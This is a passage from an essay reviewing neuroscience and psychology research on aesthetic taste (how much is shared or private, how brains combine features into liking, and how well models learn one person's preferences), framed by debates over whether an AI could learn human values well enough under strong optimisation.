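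In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) sets out the reasoning that might support fragility in general. A slightly wrong score may track the right one among familiar options. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the two scores may diverge. If they do, the option that ranks highest on the wrong score is no better on average than one picked at random. Carlsmith says this argument is not conclusive, since its defenders still have to explain when and why the scores diverge. The dessert example has the same gap. He also credits the researcher Katja Grace with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular errors. Each example leaves out an entire value, such as boredom or consciousness, whereas a model fitted to many ratings might get every value slightly wrong.

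Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument applies to people as well. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a machine that supplies experiences. If any small difference in values were disastrous under extreme optimisation, Yudkowsky would have to consider those friends as dangerous as an AI that wanted only paperclips. People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith notes that nobody has defended this assumption. He thinks many people's values would lead to a far better outcome than a world of paperclips.

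If he is right, some differences in values are survivable even when one side has a great deal of power. On a smaller scale, people with different tastes cook for each other all the time, and the dinners mostly go well. But these cooks choose among familiar dishes and can see their guests' faces.

Q Home and the pessimists would expect different answers to several factual questions:

- Does the evaluator rely on specialised machinery, or mostly on features that any good visual or auditory system would learn?
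- How much of one person's taste do other people share, and how many ratings does it take to learn the rest?
- How quickly do predictions get worse as pictures, foods or songs become less like the ones people rated?
- When a system searches hard for whatever its learned score ranks highest, do people like what it finds?
- How fast do tastes change, and how much of the change comes from the systems that cater to them?
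- Can an AI do useful work while leaving alone the parts of taste it cannot predict?

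## How specialised the brain's aesthetic machinery is

The brain's aesthetic evaluator might use features that the rest of the brain doesn't use. A general learner would then have to discover them from people's ratings, and the pessimists would be right to expect difficulty. Alternatively, the evaluator might reuse features that the brain already computes to recognise objects and follow sounds. A learner with good general features would then mainly have to learn how each person weighs them. Evidence from brain scans, twins, infants and people who lack part of the usual machinery favours reuse of features, but suggests that the connection between perception and pleasure is more specialised.

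### Features in, value out

*Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2020) develops the case for reuse into a model of how the brain arrives at a preference for art. In its linear feature summation model, the brain breaks a picture down into features and takes a weighted sum of them to determine how much the person likes the picture. This is the same arithmetic as a linear readout. The amount of each feature in a picture is the same for every viewer. Each person has their own weights, which stay the same from picture to picture, so the weights are that person's taste.

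Seven people in the laboratory rated 1,001 paintings each, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each. Most of the paintings were Cubist, Impressionist, abstract or colour-field works. The researchers started with a long list of candidate features and used a form of regression that drops those that add little to the prediction, which left thirteen. Nine were "low-level" features, such as contrast in hue, blur and the size of the largest segment of the picture. The other four were "high-level": how concrete, dynamic, warm and emotionally positive the painting was. Emotional tone is different from liking, since many people like emotionally negative paintings such as Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. Thirteen people with experience in art rated every painting on the four high-level features.

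The model predicted the ratings of all seven laboratory participants better than chance, even with weights fitted to other people. With only the low-level features, it predicted the online raters' ratings somewhat less well, but still better than chance. Low-level features also helped predict whether a painting was above or below the median on each high-level feature, so the brain could be building high-level features from low-level ones.

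A model can beat chance even if no weighted sum of thirteen features could capture much of taste. The model is also more complex than it looks, because only its last step is a sum. Someone must first judge from the painting how "concrete" it is, and in this study a panel of thirteen people did so.

### Six people and a thousand paintings

To find out whether the brain does anything like this, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) scanned six people on four days each (*Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*). Each participant saw 1,000 paintings for three seconds apiece and rated each one from 0 to 3. The scanner recorded blood-oxygen signals, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain called voxels. The group was small, but the researchers had enough data on each person to analyse every brain separately and treat each one as a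 replication.

In the areas that handle visual input first, low-level features accounted for the activity of more voxels than high-level features did. Further along the ventral stream, the visual route best known for recognising objects, the balance shifted strongly towards high-level features. A second visual route showed a similar but less tidy shift. The parietal cortex and the outer part of the prefrontal cortex carried a mixture of both kinds of feature. In all six people, activity was most strongly related to liking in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead.

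A further analysis looked for areas whose activity was coupled with the liking region while a painting was on the screen, after removing activity that the features and ratings could explain. Many of the feature-carrying voxels in the parietal and outer prefrontal cortex were coupled with the liking region, but almost none of those in the visual areas were. The pattern was quite different in the intervals between paintings. These results are what one would expect if the visual areas extract features, the parietal and outer prefrontal areas collect them, and the medial prefrontal cortex turns them into a judgment of how much the viewer likes the painting.

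The visual part of this route doesn't seem to be specialised for art. A network trained to recognise objects contained similar features in a similar order, while a copy with random weights did not reproduce the match with the brain. In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary on the group's work, Zhang and Kreiman point out that the network still needed human ratings to predict liking from those features.

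The last part of the route isn't specific to art either. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also rises with the pleasantness of food, smells, music and faces. *Toward Model Building for Visual Aesthetic Perception* (Liu, Lughofer and Zeng, 2017) cites a meta-analysis of 47 scanning experiments that found 27 regions consistently active when people appreciate visual art. It also reports that portraits produce more activity in an area that responds to faces, and landscapes in an area that responds to places. So people seem to process a painted face partly with the same machinery they use for other faces.

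All the scanning results are correlations, so they don't establish that information flows from the visual areas to the prefrontal ones. The participants were six women without art degrees who visited museums less than once a month, and experts may judge differently. The shift from low-level to high-level features was less clear in one of the six. Participants also differed a good deal in which features mattered and how much of the parietal and prefrontal cortex carried them. Nobody saw the same painting twice, so there is no noise ceiling to show how far the model falls short of a perfect one. Adding products of features improved the predictions of liking only modestly. Iigaya and colleagues suspect that some participants used things the model leaves out, such as personal memories.

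Activity in the same brain region is also weaker evidence of shared machinery than it seems. Each voxel in a scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so separate groups specialised for food and for paintings could sit within one voxel and the scanner couldn't tell them apart. People who lack one kind of pleasure but still feel the others provide a different kind of evidence.

### Hearing music and not enjoying it

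Some people get little or no pleasure from music. *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero et al., 2014) describes a group of healthy people who were neither depressed nor generally lacking in pleasure. They gave low ratings to music that others enjoy, and their bodies showed none of the usual involuntary signs of arousal when they heard it. Yet they perceived music normally and reacted to winning money much as other people do.

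*Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia*, a 2016 brain-scanning study, compared three groups of 15 people who differed in how rewarding they found music. In the group that found it least rewarding, music produced less activity in the nucleus accumbens, a hub of the brain's reward circuit, but a gambling task produced a normal amount. *Brain Connectivity Networks and the Aesthetic Experience of Music* describes an experiment in which people could spend money on clips of songs they had never heard. Activity and connections in the reward circuit, mainly in the nucleus accumbens, accounted for both the pleasure they reported and how much they were willing to pay.

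These people seem to have working hearing and a working reward system, but a weak link between the two. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* reports on BW, a person with severe musical anhedonia who had unusual connections between an auditory area and the nucleus accumbens. According to UBneuro's *understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone*, a review in a February 2026 journal issue offers a general account of how music engages the reward system and why this fails in some people.

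The link may be a matter of degree. In *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia*, Romkey, Matthews and colleagues (2025) played 51 ten-second piano clips to 17 people with the condition and 17 matched controls. The clips varied in rhythm and harmony, and listeners rated how much pleasure each one gave them and how much it made them want to move. The researchers expected people with musical anhedonia to report less pleasure, but found no significant difference between the groups. Among those with the condition, the urge to move statistically accounted for the whole effect of rhythm and harmony on pleasure, so moving may provide a second way to enjoy music. However, the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

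The diagnosis of musical anhedonia depends on a cutoff. Researchers usually pick people who score in the bottom tenth on a questionnaire about musical reward, which they have put at 65 or below, and exclude those who are depressed or have trouble perceiving music. In a large Swedish sample the average was 71 with a standard deviation of 14, so 65 would be unremarkable there. Musical anhedonia is probably the low end of a continuous range, with a few extreme cases like BW.

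Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, gave the questionnaire to 9,169 Swedish twins, including 2,305 complete pairs. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so a greater likeness between identical twins suggests a genetic influence. The scores of identical twins correlated at 0.55 and those of fraternal twins at 0.24. From this they estimated that genetic differences account for 54% of the variation in how much people enjoy music. In their best-fitting model, the rest came from experiences that twins do not share and from measurement error, with no effect from growing up in the same home.

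They then tested whether the same genetic influences affect how well people perceive music or how readily they enjoy things in general. About 12% of the genetic variation in musical enjoyment overlapped with musical perception, measured with tests of melody, pitch and rhythm. Another 18% overlapped with general sensitivity to reward, and the other 70% was separate from both. Since genetic differences account for 54% of all the variation in musical enjoyment, that separate part accounts for about 38%.

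That is good evidence that enjoying music takes more than hearing well and liking pleasant things. It doesn't establish that the brain has a module for musical pleasure. The measure of general reward sensitivity was a short questionnaire, and a broader one might account for more of the 70%. The musical questionnaire also measures how much people enjoy music, not which music they enjoy. Identical twins could both score high even if one loves opera and the other techno. How much someone enjoys music is easier for a model of taste to predict than which music they enjoy. For someone who finds all music equally dull, the model only has to predict the same low rating for every piece.

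### Judging faces without recognising them

People with prosopagnosia, or face-blindness, have severe trouble recognising anyone by their face. If judging beauty used exactly the same processing as recognising people, they should be bad at both.

Rezlescu, Susilo and colleagues (2013), in *Normal social evaluations of faces in acquired prosopagnosia*, tested four people who became face-blind after surgery, a stroke or an infection. Earlier studies had often shown faces in colour with the hair visible, which could have helped participants, so this study used grey faces without hair. Participants judged attractiveness in three tasks: rating single faces, sorting sets of six from least to most attractive, and picking the odd one out of three. The researchers scored the second and third tasks against the average ratings of a large online group.

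Two of the four, known as Florence and Kepler, performed normally on all three tests of attractiveness. Grace's ratings were unusual, but she sorted faces and picked the odd one out normally. Sandy had trouble only with sorting. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so Grace's result (p = 0.03) could well be due to chance, but Sandy's (p < 0.001) probably isn't. A mild impairment would also be hard to detect from the ratings, because even among the controls, a person's ratings correlated with the consensus at only 0.42 to 0.58 on average.

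*The hidden identity of faces* (Wegrzyn, Garlichs and colleagues, 2019) describes J, a 30-year-old woman who has been face-blind all her life and says she has failed to recognise her husband in the street. She got 37 of 72 items right on a standard test of memory for faces, while people without the condition averaged 59. Her judgments of attractiveness were ordinary. Like the controls, she found faces more attractive the more average they looked. But she was the only person tested who found average-looking faces less likable, perhaps because she has some hope of recognising distinctive ones.

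These cases show that someone can judge a face's attractiveness without knowing whose face it is. But everyone who judged attractiveness normally could still make out features and proportions, so the cases don't show that the judgment is separate from seeing the face. Judging attractiveness may also be easier than recognising a face, and so survive damage that recognition does not. To rule that out, researchers would also want to find someone who recognises faces easily but has lost all sense of which ones are attractive. J's case also shows that even two kinds of approval, finding a face attractive and finding it likable, can be separate in one person.

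### What infants look at

Infants know nothing about art, so any agreement with adults probably comes from fairly basic vision. In *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants' visual preferences*, McAdams, Chambers and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of van Gogh landscapes to 24 infants aged 18 to 40 weeks and measured how long they looked at each painting. Twenty adults saw pairs from the same set of 40 paintings and tapped the one they found more pleasant. Infants looked longer at the paintings adults preferred. The correlation was 0.35, so the two sets of scores shared only about an eighth of their variance.

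Infants and adults both favoured paintings with more variation in brightness and in the strength of the colours, but they often differed in other ways. For instance, adults liked paintings with more green in them, while infants looked longer at paintings with more edges of various kinds. In one type of analysis, measurements of colour and texture accounted for 70.5% of the variance in infants' looking and 63.4% of the variance in adults' choices. These figures overstate how much the measurements explain, because there were many measurements and only 40 paintings. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random among the paintings, the same analysis still accounted for 24% of the variance on average and sometimes for more than 50%.

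Infants may also look at something because it is easy to see or because it puzzles them, rather than because they like it. An earlier study, with eight portraits and eight landscapes, found no relationship between infants' looking and adults' preferences. The link is better supported for simpler things. Infants look longer at faces that adults find attractive, and their looking times account for almost half of the variance in adults' preferences for single colours. Some of adult taste does seem to start in ordinary early vision, though by six months infants have already had time to learn from what they see.

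### Formulas for beauty

Even if the features are general, the rule that combines them might be short enough to write down. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues review are diagrams with parts nobody knows how to quantify, such as a viewer's previous experience. A few theorists have tried to state the rule more precisely.

George Birkhoff published his measure, M = O/C, in 1933 and worked it out in most detail for polygons. Complexity, C, was the number of separate straight lines that contain the sides. Order, O, was a score that added points for properties such as symmetry and balance and deducted points for faults. A square gets one point for vertical symmetry, one for balance, two for rotational symmetry and two for fitting a horizontal and vertical grid. Its measure is therefore 6/4, or 1.5, the highest of the 90 polygons he scored.

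The formula has no term for the viewer, so it cannot predict that two people will disagree. Birkhoff chose the points himself, and anyone scoring a portrait would have to invent new ones. Dividing by complexity also implies that the simpler of two equally orderly things is always more beautiful. The psychologist Hans Eysenck later proposed multiplying order by complexity instead, which implies the reverse. The van Gogh study suggests that neither formula can be right in general, because "complexity" covers several properties that can affect preference in opposite ways. Adults preferred landscapes whose brightness was less predictable, but also landscapes with less intricate fractal detail.

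The processing fluency theory holds that beauty depends on how easily the viewer's brain processes a thing, because ease feels good. It accounts for the appeal of symmetry, rounded shapes, high contrast and repetition, all of which are easy to process. It has more trouble explaining why people enjoy suspense, dissonance or a difficult novel. Its defenders reply that people enjoy a sudden gain in ease after some difficulty, or that ease amplifies whatever feeling a thing already produces. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory much harder to refute. The evidence on rhythm is similarly mixed. Several studies found that listeners most enjoy rhythms with a medium amount of syncopation, but two recent ones found no such peak.

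*Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* turned fluency into a number. Efficient coding should leave most neurons quiet and a few very active, so the researchers measured how unequally activity was spread over the units in each layer of an object-recognition network. They used the Gini index, which economists apply to incomes:

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n · Σxᵢ)

Here the x's are the activities of the n units, in order from lowest to highest. If four units all have an activity of 2, G is 0. If three have an activity of 0 and the fourth has an activity of 8, G is 24/32, or 0.75.

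When the researchers combined the sparsity of all fifteen layers in one regression, they could explain more of people's ratings than with the best single layer. They also tried a summary of the features themselves, and then both together:

| Pictures | What people rated | Sparsity alone | Features alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 827 portrait photographs | Attractiveness | 24.7% | 4.2% | 19.8% |
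| 5,500 portrait photographs | Beauty | 28.3% | 4.2% | 29.1% |
| 1,563 figurative paintings | Beauty | 13.9% | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| 500 abstract paintings | Negative or positive emotion | 25.7% | 46.4% | 47.6% |

According to the study's summary, sparsity explained up to 28% of the variance in beauty scores, and up to 47% with features added. The 28% figure is for faces, while the 47% figure is for how positive people felt about abstract paintings, where sparsity added only about one percentage point to what the features already explained.

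The comparison put the features at a disadvantage. To keep the regression manageable, the researchers reduced each layer, which could have millions of activations, to three numbers. They acknowledge that in other work, networks trained directly on beauty ratings have explained up to 90% of the variance. The larger problem for fluency theory is that sparser activity went with more beauty in some layers and less in others, sometimes within the same part of the network. "Easy to process is beautiful" therefore fails as a general rule. A weighted sum of fifteen sparsity scores does work, but someone has to fit the weights to people's ratings.

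The psychologist Aenne Brielmann and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, combine fluency with learning. They assume that the brain keeps a model of the things it is likely to perceive and adjusts it with every new experience. The aesthetic value of something at time t is then

A(t) = w_r · r(t) + w_V · ΔV(t)

The first term, r(t), is the immediate reward, which is larger when the thing is more probable under the observer's present model. The second, ΔV(t), is how much better that model becomes at fitting what the observer expects to encounter in the long run. The two weights set how much each term matters.

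Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a song has r = 0.2 and ΔV = 0.5 on first hearing. By the twentieth hearing, r has risen to 0.9 and ΔV has fallen to 0 because there is nothing left to learn. A listener who weights both terms at 1 values the song at 0.7 at first and 0.9 later, so they come to like it more. If the listener instead weights ΔV at 3 and r at 1, the value falls from 1.7 to 0.9 and they get tired of the song. The equation produces something like boredom, which Yudkowsky's imagined mind lacked, without a separate rule.

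In simulations, a simple version of the model reproduced known effects of exposure, complexity and symmetry. Predicting what one visitor will think of one painting is much harder, because the equation requires that visitor's internal model and expectations about the future, which nobody can measure directly. The equation also has no term for what a picture shows, so a photograph's familiarity and ease of processing raise its predicted appeal even if it shows a blocked drain.

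Musical anhedonia is hard to explain with either the fluency theory or Brielmann and Dayan's theory. People with the condition score normally on tests of melody and rhythm, so they presumably process music about as easily as anyone and learn its patterns about as well. Under both theories, we would expect them to enjoy it. Brielmann and Dayan could set the two weights in their equation close to zero for music alone, but the equation gives no reason why the weights should differ between the senses.

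### Learning what to like

Reinforcement learning could explain where weights come from. In reinforcement learning, a system improves its predictions of reward by comparing them with the rewards it gets. Aleem, Correa-Herran and Grzywacz (2020), in *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values*, propose that aesthetic value is such a prediction. On their account, someone looks at an apple, predicts how good it will taste, eats it and corrects the prediction. When they later see a painting of an apple, they like it because it has some of the same colours and shapes, which trigger some of the same prediction.

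The prediction is again a weighted sum, this time multiplied by motivation:

v = m · (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ)

The u's describe what the senses take in, and m runs from 0 for no interest to 1 for full interest. After each experience, every weight changes by

Δwⱼ = ε · m · (r* − Σwₖuₖ) · uⱼ

where r* is the reward that a fully motivated person would get and ε sets the speed of learning. Take a single feature, redness, with u = 1, a reward of 10, a starting weight of 0 and ε = 0.5. After three apples, a hungry person with m = 1 has a weight of 8.75 on redness. Someone with m = 0.2 has reached only 2.71, and someone with no appetite at all has learned nothing.

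In simulations, people with different motivations develop different tastes, as do societies that reward different things. Tastes also keep fluctuating as people have new experiences. This provides a possible mechanism for the instability of taste that Manheim suspects. The model also includes a way for new values to grow out of old ones, which Q Home's account lacked. However, this growth depends on resemblance between features, and the equations don't ensure that the resulting values are easy to understand.

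The learning account and the linear feature summation model fit together well. If learned associations attach to features rather than whole pictures, they carry over to any new painting that has those features. This would answer Iigaya and colleagues' objection that learned associations alone cannot explain how people judge paintings they have never seen.

Aleem and colleagues support their framework with mathematics and simulation, not a new experiment on people. The framework explains how a taste spreads from apples to pictures of apples but takes the original reward, r*, as given. For food, r* might be sugar and calories. For a string quartet, the reward is much less clear. It could be the pleasure of the music, but that pleasure is what needs explaining. The researchers attribute a taste for symmetry, contrast and rounded shapes to evolution, and assume a linear rule for simplicity.

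### Which parts are general

The visual features used in aesthetic judgment look general-purpose. They appear in an order that suits object recognition, a network trained to recognise objects also has them, and some seem to hold infants' attention before the infants have learned anything about art. The way the brain values rewards also looks general-purpose, since the same regions respond to money, food and music. The evidence for general-purpose machinery is weaker for smell and flavour, because none of these studies traced the features from the senses to the final judgment.

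The connections between the sensory and reward systems look more specialised. Some people can hear music without their reward system responding to it, and most of the genetic influence on enjoying music is separate from the genetic influence on hearing it well or enjoying things in general. The strength of these connections depends on some mixture of inheritance, appetite and experience, and no published formula predicts it.

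This division suits a general learner, because a system trained on ordinary images can acquire much of what the evaluator uses without any ratings. It doesn't help Q Home's second premise in the same way, because a list of what makes things easier or harder to enjoy would have to include the evaluator's weights, which depend on a person's genes and history as well as on what is in front of them.

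## How much of taste is shared, and whether one person's can be learned

If everyone gave the features of a picture nearly the same weights, an engineer could fit one function to ratings from anybody. If the weights differ a good deal, each person needs a separate function, and the average of those functions may describe nobody. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from average ratings, so they ask the same people to rate the same things twice.

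### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose a woman gives a face 6 out of 7. Perhaps most people find that face attractive, or perhaps she gives everyone high ratings. The face may also appeal to her in particular, or she may just have been in a generous mood at that moment. The standard analysis treats her rating as a sum of these influences:

rating = overall average + stimulus + judge + (judge × stimulus) + error

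The stimulus term is how far this face's average rating lies above or below that of other faces. The judge term is how generously this judge rates faces in general. The judge × stimulus interaction is the part of her opinion of this face that the other two terms don't explain and that recurs when she rates it again. The part that doesn't recur is error. With only one rating per face, nobody could separate the interaction from error, and a real private taste would look like noise.

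The next step is to estimate how much each term varies. The variance of the stimulus term measures shared taste, and the variance of the interaction measures private taste. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp, who applied this method to facial attractiveness in 2006, combined the two in a *beholder index*:

b₁ = V(judge × stimulus) / [V(judge × stimulus) + V(stimulus)]

The index is 0 if all stable differences between the faces are shared and 1 if they are all private. A second version, b₂, adds the judge variance to both the numerator and the denominator, which assumes that a judge who gives higher ratings likes all the faces more. But the judge may just tend to use the top of the scale, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

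Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, and to do it again a week later. Half of them rated by their own taste. Their ratings had these variances:

| Source of variance | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus (shared taste) | 0.460 | 1.179 |
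| Judge × stimulus (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Judge | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.480 |

For artworks, b₁ is 1.342/(1.342 + 0.460), or 0.74. For faces, it is 0.677/(0.677 + 1.179), or 0.36. The second version gives 0.79 for artworks and 0.44 for faces. So roughly three quarters of these women's stable taste in abstract art was private, compared with somewhat more than a third of their stable taste in faces.

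We can use the same numbers to calculate how well a model could predict one woman's ratings. How generously she rates overall doesn't affect a correlation within one person, so we leave that variance out, and the total for artworks is 0.460 + 1.342 + 0.653 = 2.455. A model that captured shared taste perfectly but had no information about her would reach a correlation of √(0.460/2.455), or about 0.43. A model that also captured her private taste would reach √(1.802/2.455), or 0.86. For faces, the two limits are 0.71 and 0.89. Ignoring private taste therefore lowers the achievable correlation far more for abstract art than for faces.

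Each woman's taste in abstract art was fairly steady, at least over a week, but mostly not shared with the other women. Their first ratings and retest ratings correlated at 0.71 for artworks, not much below the 0.80 for faces, which suggests that opinions about abstract art are not mostly noise. Agreement between two different women was only about 0.2 for artworks and 0.5 for faces.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) points out that many papers hide this pattern by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures only how reliable the average rating is. Alpha was 0.92 for the abstract artworks, although any two women barely agreed on them.

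The other half of the women in Vienna guessed how people in general would rate each picture. Their average guesses correlated with the first group's average tastes at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for artworks. The template that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a person's own brain, seems to help much less with abstract art, so an AI that struggles to guess a stranger's taste in it is struggling with a task that isn't easy for people either.

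Leder and colleagues did not test whether the difference between artworks and faces was statistically significant, because they knew of no adequate method. Their result for faces matches an earlier one by Hönekopp, who found a b₁ of 0.37 and a b₂ of 0.53 for women judging men, and concluded that shared and private taste contribute about equally to judgments of attractiveness.

### Other pictures, other people

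A beholder index depends on the pictures as well as the people. If a researcher picks only faces that most people find about equally attractive, the stimulus variance shrinks towards zero and the index rises towards 1, even though nobody's taste has changed. To guard against this, the Vienna group ran pilot studies and chose sets that included both liked and disliked pictures.

Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, did nearly the opposite and chose three fairly similar abstract works, by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter. A hundred students rated the works on 14 scales. They agreed on whether a work looked warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the other eleven scales, and agreement on liking was especially low. Using similar works makes low agreement more likely on every scale, so the differences in agreement between scales are more informative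 than the levels themselves. People can agree that a painting looks warm and still disagree about whether they like it, so a model that describes paintings as most people would has not necessarily learned anyone's preferences.

Half of these students studied art history, but their training made little difference to agreement. Philosophers since Hume have suggested that trained judges would converge on the right verdict, though Hume had more seasoned critics in mind than these students, whose average age was about 24.

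Kramer and colleagues describe a study in which Americans and the Tsimane, an isolated people in the Bolivian Amazon, rated each other's faces. Agreement on attractiveness was fairly high both within and between the two groups, though private taste could still account for a large share of the judgments within each group. In Kramer and colleagues' own experiment, which had only ten raters for each trait, private taste also played a substantial part in judgments of how trustworthy and how dominant a face looks.

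On the origins of private taste, *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reports that earlier studies attribute individual differences in judgments of faces mainly to experience, not genes. The Swedish twin study found a large genetic share in musical enjoyment, but the two results could both hold because they concern different terms in the sum. How much someone enjoys music in general resembles the judge term, while a preference for particular faces belongs to the interaction.

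Experience may shape taste partly through personal meaning. *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* reports that people found artworks more appealing if they rated them as relevant to themselves. Liking a picture could make it seem relevant, so the researchers also created pictures designed to be relevant to each participant. They used a neural network to redraw photographs that matched the participant's attributes, such as autobiographical memories, in the style of existing artworks. The 45 participants preferred these pictures to matched controls and liked them about as much as human-made art. A model that has only the pixels and other people's ratings cannot account for a man loving a painting of a harbour because he learned to swim there.

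### What the differences consist of

Two people's tastes can differ in several ways, and each requires something very different of a learner. Both people may prefer bright colours, one strongly and the other slightly. One may prefer abstract paintings and the other figurative ones, so a property that makes one person like a picture more makes the other like it less. Or a person may be attached to particular pictures, as with the harbour, for reasons that no general property captures.

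Higashi built a model for each of these possibilities and compared them on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The models represent each picture by its position on a few shared dimensions and each person by four numbers, estimated from some of that person's judgments. Higashi tested how well the models predicted the remaining judgments of people left out of training.

For faces, letting each person weight the shared dimensions more or less strongly was enough. Allowing someone to reverse a dimension hardly helped in most of the face datasets, and including attachments to particular faces did not improve predictions for unseen faces. In one dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and none had weights that ran opposite to the population's overall. People therefore judge faces by something close to a single function, with weights that vary from person to person.

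For artworks, by contrast, 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population on the dimension that runs from abstract to figurative. For 9.6%, the weights as a whole pointed the other way. The weights spread continuously from one side to the other, so these people did not form a separate group. When a different set of raters judged the same artworks, far fewer fell on the opposite side, so the 28% figure depends on who is rating.

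A few numbers per person capture at least some of the disagreement about faces and artworks, which is encouraging for a general learner. But Higashi used only faces to fit the model that includes people's attachments to particular pictures. It is still unclear how much of private taste in art consists of such attachments, though the experiment with personal photographs suggests that it could be a fair amount.

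### Learning one person's taste

Much of the research on personal taste in pictures uses two datasets, PARA and LAPIS. According to *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025), PARA contains 31,220 photographs and ratings from 438 people, and LAPIS contains 11,723 artworks and ratings from 578. About 25 people rated each picture. Both also record facts about the raters, such as age, education and experience with art, which some models use as extra inputs. In Higashi's models, however, the four numbers that summarised a person's taste did not reveal their self-reported demographics.

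The simplest way to model someone's taste is to fit a linear readout of a vision-language model's features to that person's ratings alone. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* did this for 200 people from each dataset, with either 10 or 100 ratings per person, and tested the readouts on 50 more pictures. The readouts did substantially better than the same models did when shown some of the person's ratings and asked for a score in words. They also beat fine-tuning, which trains the model further to produce the ratings itself. The features evidently contain information about a person's taste that the models don't use well in their written answers.

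The same work identifies a problem with earlier results on PARA, which pooled all raters before computing a correlation. Suppose Ann rates two photographs 4 and 5, and Ben rates them 1 and 2. A model that predicts 4.5 for everything Ann sees and 1.5 for everything Ben sees gets a pooled correlation of 0.95, even though it does not predict which photograph either of them prefers. Computing the correlation separately for each person and then averaging avoids this problem.

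The other approach starts from the taste of a group and adjusts it to fit one person. For photographs, the adjustment adds little at first. Ten personal ratings produced only a tiny gain in the work by Jadhav and colleagues. Artworks leave more room for improvement. The table gives Higashi's gains in correlation over a model that treats everyone alike.

| What people rated | Ratings used from each person | Gain from adjusting the weights | Further gain from allowing reversals |
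|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (2,501 raters) | 20 | 0.033 | None found |
| Artworks in LAPIS (553 raters) | 20 | 0.092 | 0.011 |
| Artworks in LAPIS (about 550 raters) | 100 | 0.123 | 0.021 |
| Photographs in EVA (175 raters) | 100 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Photographs in AADB (55 raters) | 100 | 0.029 | 0.003 |

For artworks, the first 20 ratings bring most of the gain, and the next 80 add about 0.04. The gain was the same for artworks not used in training, so the models had learned something about the person that carries over to new pictures. The results on reversals differ between the two sets of photographs, and Higashi could not determine why. For smells, the models showed no reliable personal gain, though only 55 people had rated the smells.

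These gains are real but modest compared with the amount of private taste. Twenty ratings of faces raised the correlation from 0.590 to 0.622, which corresponds to explaining roughly 4 percentage points more of the variance in a person's ratings. In the Vienna data, private taste made up about 29% of that variance. The comparison is rough because the faces and raters were different, but twenty ratings probably weren't enough to learn most of people's private taste in faces.

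Ratings of one kind of thing might help with another. Pham and Chikazoe (2026), in *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior*, tested this with 37 Japanese participants, who put prices on artworks and ranked faces and scenes. Their model predicts a person's opinion from those of similar people, as a film recommendation service might. In its basic form, the method is

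prediction = own average + Σ s · (other's rating − other's average) / Σ|s|

where s is how similar the other person's taste has been so far. Say Anna's average is 4. Ben, with a similarity of 0.6, rated a painting 2 points above his average, and Clara, with a similarity of 0.2, rated it 1 point below hers. The prediction for Anna is 4 + (1.2 − 0.2)/0.8, or 5.25.

Predictions of people's opinions about art correlated with their real opinions at 0.55 on average when the similarities came from art, and at 0.35 when they came from faces. The 0.35 doesn't measure private taste alone, because any average of other people's opinions includes some shared taste. Taste does seem to carry over a little from faces to paintings. The more direct evidence is that pairs of people who agreed about one kind of picture tended to agree about another, with a correlation of at most 0.39. The method can't predict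 opinions of a painting nobody has rated yet.

Pham and Chikazoe suspect that a common pathway through the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, explains the link, but they recorded no brain activity. Reading preferences from the brain could in principle spare people from rating anything. Using brain scans, Iigaya and colleagues found activity that rose and fell with liking, but they needed each participant's ratings to find it, so the scans supplemented the ratings rather than replacing them.

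### The case against a single standard

Better predictions would not satisfy critics who think matching people's present taste is the wrong aim. Among them, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that an average preference exists as a statistic, but argue that a generator trained to satisfy it serves an imaginary person instead of its actual users. Someone who asks for a bleak or ugly picture may want exactly that, as the Dadaists did when they used ugliness to confront the First World War. Builders of reward models often make the problem worse by filtering out examples on which raters disagree, since the disagreement may reflect differences in personal taste.

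The philosopher Emanuele Arielli (2024) writes in *Made by and for humans?* that the same photograph of a sunset can be beautiful to one person and kitsch to another, partly because people use taste to set themselves apart from other social groups. If so, a person's judgment of a picture depends partly on who else likes it, and a model given only the picture cannot reproduce that judgment. Arielli expects systems that aim for the average to produce kitsch. He also worries that personalized models could confine people to their existing preferences and leave them with less culture in common.

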